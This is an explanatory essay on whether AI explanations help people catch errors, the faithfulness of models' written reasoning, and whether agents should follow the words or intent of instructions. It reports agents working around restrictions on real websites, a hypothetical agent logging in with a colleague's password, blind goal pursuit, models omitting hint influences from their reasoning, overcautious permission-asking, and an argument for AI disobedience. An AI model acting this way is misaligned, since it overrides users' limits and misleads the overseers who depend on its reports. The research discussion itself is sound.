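On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits, because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size. The same path written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it went through a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted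 fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Mazes suit explanations unusually well because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, however the AI found it. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. By contrast, a loan officer who learns from the explanation of the refused loan that the applicant's income took 16 points off the score and debt took off 18 still does not know whether the applicant would have repaid.

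Explanations seem most likely to expose errors when they include something people can check faster than they could do the whole task. For example, an AI agent asked to find the cheapest flight could list the fares it compared, with a link to each. The user could check a few of them in a minute and would learn more than from a paragraph about how carefully the agent had searched.

Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's reasons, for instance by delaying the explanation. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, this approach reduced overreliance but also made people reject more good advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses explanations by asking customers which they prefer may not choose the ones that help them most.

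### Averages over many experiments

Results from reviews and mazes cannot show how large the benefit of explanations usually is. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people's decisions were either right or wrong. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring can be compared.

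| What people had | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanations | No support | 0.52 |
| Advice and explanations | Advice alone, all studies | 0.09 |
| | Low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| | Some risk of bias | 0.11 |
| | High risk of bias | 0.28 |

A difference of 0.09 means that an average person with explanations does better than about 54 percent of people who get only the advice, compared with 50 percent if the explanations had no effect. The difference of 0.52 corresponds to about 70 percent. Most of that larger gain probably comes from the advice, although the two comparisons involve different groups of participants.

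The true effect may be even smaller than 0.09, because the studies with the lowest risk of bias found the smallest benefit. Haag rated this risk by asking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had excluded participants afterwards. A smaller meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had found no effect of explanations beyond that of the advice. Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactuals and examples).

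Haag's figures measure the share of correct decisions, so they cannot show whether people caught more of the AI's errors. A small change in accuracy could accompany a large change in overreliance, as it did in the bank's test.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers that had tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with the AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to either result.

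It mattered much more who was better at the task. Average synergy was 0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the same researchers used two tasks with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
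| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, better design may not be enough to make explanations help people notice errors. People most need that help with systems that usually outperform them, and they are least able to judge those systems' reasons.

Most of the experiments in that analysis used AI that predates today's language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, of 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report average synergy of −0.35 in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. This time, people gained more from an AI that explained itself than from one that did not. But this result measures the gain over people working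 alone, and it compares different experiments. The experiments with explanations may also have had better AI or more suitable tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory.

### Learning from the right answers

The typical participant in the 74 papers of 2024 judged about 30 cases in a single session, had no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think such experiments make collaboration look worse than it is. Without outcome feedback, people cannot learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. A loan officer who gets feedback might notice that the software is often wrong about seasonal workers when it cites a high income, and start checking those cases.

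Berger and colleagues re-analysed the 74 papers to see whether outcome feedback made a difference. Average synergy was −0.31 (95 percent interval −0.48 to −0.11) in studies with explanations but no feedback. It was 0.30 in studies with both, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true average could well be zero. They found no evidence that feedback mattered in studies without explanations.

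The contrast is large, but feedback may not be the cause. Only ten of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and none of them randomly assigned which participants received it. Those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways. For instance, Bansal and colleagues gave feedback but used an AI no better than its users, which makes synergy easier to achieve.

On the beer reviews, people with feedback and explanations beat the AI by four points, which fits the pattern that Berger and colleagues describe. But people with feedback alone beat it by five, so positive synergy doesn't mean that the explanations helped.

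The re-analysis is a good reason to run an experiment that randomly assigns people to get explanations, feedback, both or neither, and has them judge enough cases to learn from them. It is not yet enough evidence to promise a hospital or bank that adding feedback will make its explanations work.

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn and colleagues (2021) varied both outcome feedback and information about how the model worked. In two experiments, feedback increased the weight people gave to the AI's predictions more strongly and reliably than the information did. This result concerns trust, which is useful only when the AI is trustworthy.

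In many jobs, outcome feedback comes late or covers only some of the decisions. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays a loan, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Explaining in advance where an AI tends to go wrong could reduce how much people have to learn from outcomes. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Tobias Rieger and colleagues, published in 2025, in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a dynamic control task, where people have to keep a changing process on course. This kind of explanation can cover only weaknesses that somebody has already found, but it gives people reason to doubt the AI before they read a persuasive case for a wrong answer.

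### Explanations written by language models

Language models write more fluently than the tools in most of the older experiments, which could make their explanations easier to check or just more persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Three quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

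None of the explanation styles made a meaningful difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggests that much of the increase in agreement with the AI when it gave explanations came from cases in which it was wrong. Participants learned the right answer after every case, but this feedback did not make the explanations useful either, though twenty cases may be too few to learn much from.

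*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small benefit from explanations in ordinary language. The share of cases in which people correctly followed or overrode the AI's advice rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was broken down. The gain came from people following right advice more often. They overrode 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

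The most encouraging result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave university students ten difficult LSAT questions and advice from ChatGPT that was right on six of them. Students who saw only the advice answered 48.5 percent of the questions correctly. Those who also saw ChatGPT's explanations answered 72.5 percent correctly, well above ChatGPT's own 60 percent. They accepted 89 percent of the right advice, compared with 63 percent for students who saw only the advice. When the advice was wrong, they found the right answer 48 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent.

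There is little evidence that explanations help people notice when the system is wrong, as their supporters hope. Cohen and colleagues had 20 students in each group and gave each student four wrong pieces of advice, so the improvement amounts to 38 errors caught out of 80 instead of 22. They also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for catching errors, so one may be a copying mistake. Explanations from the study by Bansal and colleagues, which a researcher had based on a test-preparation book, raised accuracy only to 55.5 percent. Those explanations were at most two sentences long, which may have left readers with less to check.

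The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one study, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally its explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent when they saw the AI's answer and was 49 percent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but increased after the explanation. A larger study with 100 students again found no significant benefit from adding explanations to the AI's answer.

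Cohen and colleagues think the difference may partly depend on how well an explanation fits the task. A reader can compare a written argument with a written question step by step, but has to turn a description of shapes and positions back into a picture. This would be consistent with the maze studies, where highlighting a path helped but describing it in words did not. But the LSAT and puzzle studies also used different AI models, so the task may not fully explain the difference.

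Explanations can also help and mislead the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment in which 200 people judged prices with an AI's help. They studied when people gave up a correct answer because the AI recommended a wrong one. Explanations made this mistake less likely by making the system seem more transparent. But they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and their sense that the AI was responsible for the result, and people who felt this way made the mistake more often. The researchers measured trust and responsibility but did not vary them separately, so this account is plausible but not yet proven.

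Trained professionals might do better than the novices tested in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. An experienced doctor can recognise a bad medical reason, such as the asthma rule, that a member of the public would miss, but may have less time to read the explanation.

### Whether the explanations are true

These experiments mostly tested how people react to explanations, whether or not the explanations were faithful. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the answer. The maze paths came from a simulated AI. The explanations that Bansal and colleagues took from a person could not have been faithful, because that person had no part in the AI's decisions. An operator who uses a language model's explanations also needs to know how often they leave out the real reason.

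Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. Then they ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably influenced it. If the model then justifies C using only the facts of the question, without mentioning the professor, its written reasoning has left out that influence.

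According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a test of this kind that Anthropic published in 2025 found low rates of faithfulness in commercial reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, from nine model families, and found the same problem. The most faithful model scored 50 percentage points higher than the least faithful, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's. The rate also depended on the kind of hint.

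The result also depends on which text one reads. Reasoning models first write a "thinking" text, which users may not see, and then an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had influenced 12 downloadable models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |
| In the answer, with or without the thinking text | 32.8% |

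Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with almost nine out of ten for someone who could also read the thinking text. Access to that text could matter more to an operator than a better-written explanation, although a long task produces far more of it than anyone can read.

Hint tests cover only one kind of influence, which researchers choose because it is easy to add and remove, and a model might disclose other influences more or less often. *Lie to Me* cites work by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that reasoning can be faithful without explicitly mentioning the hint. A program that searches only for explicit mentions would therefore count some faithful reasoning as unfaithful.

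The downloadable models in these tests are also weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The findings Lindsey reports for Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that stronger models may leave more out of their written reasoning, but Lindsey gives no rate that can be compared with the hint test results.

The faithfulness of an explanation matters less when people can check the answer directly. A path through a maze is good evidence for an exit even if the AI found the exit in some other way. But even a faithful account of a bad inference can persuade a reader who doesn't notice the error. Faithfulness matters most when people have to judge a system by its reasons or use those reasons to predict what it will do next. If an AI agent changes a program and deletes an old file along the way, its user can run the program to see whether it works, but may have only the agent's explanation of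 why the file had to be deleted.

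## Should a system follow the words or the intention?

A user asks an AI agent to fix a program, and the agent deletes an old file along the way. The user will be glad if the file was causing the fault, but will wish the agent had kept to the request if the file held the only copy of some important settings. An agent that follows only the words of the request leaves the file alone in both cases, while one that follows the intention has to work out which case it is in.

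People have tended to treat literal instruction following as a defect since Wiener compared machines to a talisman that grants wishes exactly as worded. But some language model developers have made their models more literal on purpose.

### The case for following the words

Suppose a company uses a language model to copy the date, supplier and total from 10,000 invoices into a spreadsheet. On a few invoices, the printed total does not match the sum of the items. A literal system copies the printed total every time. A system that follows intentions may infer that the company wants correct figures and change some of the totals, depending on details that nobody anticipated. The company's accountants could work with either rule, but they need to know which one the system applied to each invoice.

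Literal behaviour is also easier to check. Anyone can compare the spreadsheet with the instruction, but only the person who gave the instruction can say whether the system guessed their wishes correctly. Decisions also stay with that person, who can reread a badly worded instruction, find the fault and correct it. OpenAI tells developers that if GPT-4.1, a language model released in 2025, behaves unexpectedly, one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct it.

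### The case for following the intention

No instruction can state every condition. Someone who asks a colleague to book a restaurant does not add that it should be open that evening and in the same city. With a literal system, the user must write out all such conditions, which takes effort, and the worst omissions are the ones the user never thought of. A system with information about what people usually want can cover conditions that nobody listed and avoid absurd results, such as the hospital robot stuck all night behind a sleeping patient.

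Users can help by giving the reason for an instruction, as commanders do when they state their intent. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a user asks for no ellipses and explains that software will read the text aloud and cannot pronounce them. A model given this reason may also avoid other symbols the software cannot pronounce, which the rule alone would not have covered.

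The main objection to following the intention is that people cannot easily foresee a wrong guess. A careful writer can often predict how a literal system will go wrong by rereading the instruction in the least charitable way. A wrong guess about intention depends on the system's assumptions about the user, which the user normally cannot see. It may also come after dozens of good guesses, when the user has stopped checking.

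The choice between words and intention is a matter of degree, because even a literal system has to interpret words. "Clear the temporary folder" does not specify whether to delete files that are in use, so a system cannot obey it without assuming something about what the user wants.

### How developers have set the balance

OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred more freely what users meant. OpenAI warned developers that their existing prompts (the instructions they give a model) might stop working, because the new model relied less on unstated rules. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes similar behaviour in a 2026 model, which does not extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests that nobody made, especially at settings that limit how much it thinks. A user who wants the same formatting in every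 section has to say so. According to Anthropic, this precision suits carefully written prompts and work that needs predictable results, such as extracting data.

A model that follows instructions more closely can seem less capable. Anthropic warns that when developers tell Opus 4.8 to report only serious faults in a code review, it may search as thoroughly as earlier models and find more faults but report fewer, because it applies the developers' threshold more faithfully. Developers who count reported faults might conclude that it is worse at finding them. Anthropic recommends asking for every fault, with an estimate of its severity, and filtering the list in a separate step.

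A model that follows instructions literally can still have freedom in how it does a task if the instructions describe a result. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes a model that reads prompts "in a literal and thorough manner", but advises developers to state the outcome they want and let the model choose the steps. It recommends keeping words like "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions.

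OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions, and that it may stop when the user expected it to continue. According to *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear.

Recent Claude models can be too hesitant or do more than the user asked. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model sometimes asks permission for a step the user has already requested, and sometimes repairs nearby code that nobody mentioned. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives the example of the model drafting an email nobody asked for. For Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model, Anthropic lists approvals and "caution that builds up" among the differences from earlier models.

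Developers who build products on these models can further change how literally the models take requests. If a user writes "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only make suggestions, even if the user wanted it to make the changes. Anthropic offers developers two standing instructions for such cases, one to act by default and the other to act only on an explicit request. The same sentence can therefore lead to edited files in one product and a list of ideas in another, and users may never see the instruction that causes the difference.

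These guides are advice to customers and contain few measurements. In one, Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to report problems outside its task instead of fixing them substantially reduced unrequested additions without measurably changing how often the model succeeded. At least in programming, then, a model can stay within the limits of a request without doing the work any worse.

### What people expect and how well models infer

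Many people who work with AI expect it to take instructions literally. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals with long experience of AI tools to write instructions for a project lasting several months, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI system. The participants had 20 minutes for each version. The instructions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

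When instructing a colleague, participants mostly explained the goal and why it mattered. When instructing the AI, they prescribed the exact outputs, and many also listed sources to use and points at which to stop and report. Petridis and colleagues summarise the participants' view of AI as a "literal executor" that follows the letter of an instruction but not its spirit. One participant worried that an AI told to use a database would choose a powerful but very hard to maintain one, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simpler. Another expected the AI to "steamroll right ahead" and required a daily report. They feared that the AI would read their instructions too narrowly and that it would not stop when the instructions no longer covered the situation.

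Nobody carried out the projects, so the study measured what people believed about AI but did not test whether the longer instructions worked better. Those beliefs were also about older systems, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. Relying on outdated beliefs can lead to worse results. OpenAI warns that detailed procedures written for earlier models may make GPT-5.5 overlook better approaches or answer mechanically.

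*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests how well models infer unstated goals, using a simple game in which a person wants to reach a gem behind locked doors and a helper fetches the keys. In one case the person walks up to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" A yellow door stands between the red door and the gem, so a good helper brings the yellow key too, whereas a literal helper brings only the red one.

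The instructions were clear in eight of the 20 cases and incomplete or ambiguous in the other 12. Fifty-two students played the helper in ten cases each. The models received nearly the same information as the students. In a second version, they also received seven worked examples and extra rules, including one to infer the person's goal from their movements as well as their words. The table shows how often each helper identified the goal.

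| Helper | Nearly the same information as people | With worked examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | – |

With only 20 cases, GPT-4o's lead over the students is about one case. The students also saw animated pictures of the game while the models got it as text, so some of the models' errors may come from misreading the grid. All three models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

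GPT-4o identified ten goals in the first version and 17 in the second without any further training, so a model that behaves literally may be able to infer more than it normally does. A system that infers intentions as well as people do will still be wrong fairly often, because some instructions are hard for anyone. In one case the person asked for "the red key" when there were two, and only 56 percent of the students worked out the goal.

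### Gaps that people left on purpose

Sometimes a system should infer that nobody wants it to act yet. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) studied this in mathematics in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. To leave a step for later, they write "sorry" in its place, and the computer accepts the rest. They may have skipped the step only because it is tedious, but they may also expect to change the statement, know that it is false as written, or be waiting for someone else's result.

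Gyevnár and DeDeo replayed the histories of nine such projects, with more than 6,000 recorded sets of changes. At each point, they gave an AI agent the files as they were at the time, told it to "take the next step", and compared its changes with what the mathematicians had done next. The table shows how often the changes affected parts of the proof that contained a marked gap.

| Who made the changes | Share made to parts with a marked gap |
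|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% |

The agents treated each marker as a request for help. Mathematicians spent more of their effort on the surrounding argument, sometimes restating a step to make the gap easier to fill. They were at least eight times as likely as the agents to delete something. Between 25 percent (GPT-5.2) and 48 percent (Claude) of the gaps the agents chose to work on were later restated, so an agent's proof of the old statement might have been wasted.

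Gyevnár and DeDeo accept that the agents' reading was not unreasonable, since the instruction gave them almost no information and the markers were the only explicit sign of unfinished work. Even when a statement later changed, an early attempt to prove it may have been useful, because trying to prove a statement is one way to discover that it needs changing. The agents also had no mathematician to consult. Even so, the study exposes a weakness in the case for inferring intentions, because the agents had access to the whole project but the reasons for leaving a gap were often unwritten.

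Agents that operate a computer through its screen also tend to go ahead when they should stop. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), Shayegani, Hines and colleagues call this blind goal-directedness, which means pursuing a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in the circumstances. They wrote 90 tasks in which the context made an innocent request harmful, the request was ambiguous, or the goal was contradictory or impossible. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, did this in about 81 percent of cases on average. Cautionary instructions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke it, so the figure does not show how common it is in ordinary use, and newer models may do better.

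### When a question is worth its cost

A system that is unsure what somebody wants can ask. Questions interrupt people, though, and a system that asks about everything saves its user very little work. Suppose the system is confident in its best guess with probability *p*, a wrong guess would cost *L*, and a question costs *c*. If the system acts on its guess, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks and gets a clear answer, the cost is *c*. It should therefore ask when

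$$(1-p)\,L>c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad L>\frac{c}{1-p}$$

In the earlier example, the system was 73 percent confident that "clear the temporary folder" meant deleting only the unused files. It should ask when a mistake would be more than 1 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.7, times as bad as interrupting the user with a question. If it were 99 percent confident, it should ask only when a mistake would be more than 100 times as bad.

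Some mistakes do much more harm than others, so the system should compare asking with the action that has the lowest expected harm. That action may not match its best guess about what the user wants. Suppose again that deleting files the user wanted does 100 units of harm. Leaving unwanted files behind usually does 1 unit, but it does 50 if the user is about to sell the computer and the files are private. The table gives the expected harm of each choice, keeping the probabilities the same for simplicity.

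| What the system does | Unwanted files cost 1 | Unwanted files cost 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes only unused files | 0.27 | 13.5 |
| Deletes every file | 73 | 73 |
| Asks first | 1 | 1 |

Normally the system should delete the unused files without asking and report which ones it kept. Before a sale, it should ask.

OpenAI and Anthropic give much the same rule in their sample instructions. OpenAI suggests telling GPT-5.5 to ask only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5.1 to check with the user only when different readings of a request would lead to materially different work. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI adds an instruction to ask before doing anything destructive or irreversible.

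Developers can also make questions easier to answer and reduce the delay they cause. OpenAI advises having GPT-6 do all the work it is already allowed to do before asking for approval, so that the user can judge a finished result instead of a vague proposal. With GPT-6.2, a developer can add a tool that sends the user a question while the model continues with work that does not depend on the answer. An agent working overnight with nobody to answer its questions has to choose actions it can undo and state its assumptions. Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5.1 when nobody is watching, but warns that doing so can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

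An agent has more reason to ask questions when a task is long. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that the more work Claude does, the more often it meets something its instructions did not cover and has to guess what the user wants. If each guess has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the guesses are independent, the chance that all 20 of 20 guesses are right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent. Asking 20 questions would annoy the user, so the agent should ask early about the few choices that most of the later work depends on.

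The rule works only if the system estimates its own uncertainty accurately. Suppose a mistake would mean a loss of 50, and a system reports 99 percent confidence when 73 percent would be accurate. It will calculate an expected loss of 0.5 and go ahead, although the true figure is 13.5. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues found evidence of this problem in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). They gave agents descriptions of software faults, some with important details removed, and let them question a simulated user that had those details. The answers improved the agents' work considerably, but the agents had difficulty telling which descriptions were incomplete. Those agents are now old and the simulated user never got tired or annoyed, so the experiment does not show how often a current agent should interrupt a real person.

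### When the goal conflicts with a limit

An agent can also understand the goal perfectly and pursue it too far. Suppose a user asks an agent to download a report and tells it not to use anybody else's account. The report is behind a login page, and the agent finds a colleague's password in a shared file. If it reasons only from what the user seems to want most, it may treat the user's instruction as an obstacle and log in as the colleague.

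*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes real cases of this kind. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the draft cannot show how a model trained on it would behave.

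A system has good reason to read limits more literally than goals. A goal usually concerns what the user wants, which the system has some chance of inferring. A limit often protects people outside the conversation, such as the colleague whose password the agent used, or guards against a danger the system cannot see. In such cases, *L* in the rule for asking is large and the system is likely to underestimate it.

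The hospital robot still gets stuck if it reads limits literally. But it can message the nurse that a patient is asleep on the bench and ask whether it may pass, rather than wait until morning or decide for itself that the order does not apply. Answering takes the nurse a few seconds, and she may know that the patient tends to wake up suddenly and walk off.

Asking does not help when there is no time for an answer, or when the person giving the order is mistaken. Reuth Mirsky argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) that AI teammates should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its owner tells it to walk and a car is coming. A dog that always obeyed would lead its owner into the car's path. The same argument applies to an agent told to delete a folder by a user who does not realise that the folder contains the only backup.

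Much of this is compatible with a code like Microsoft's. The guide dog refuses to step into the road, but it does not drag its owner to a different destination. Similarly, an agent that declines to delete the backup and explains why has failed its task but left the decision with the user, who can insist.

The two positions conflict when the system can prevent harm only by overriding a person. The US Air Force accepted such overrides in the software that keeps its fighters from hitting the ground. The designers decided in advance when the software could act, and pilots know it is there. MCAS could also work against the pilots, but before the first crash they did not know it existed.
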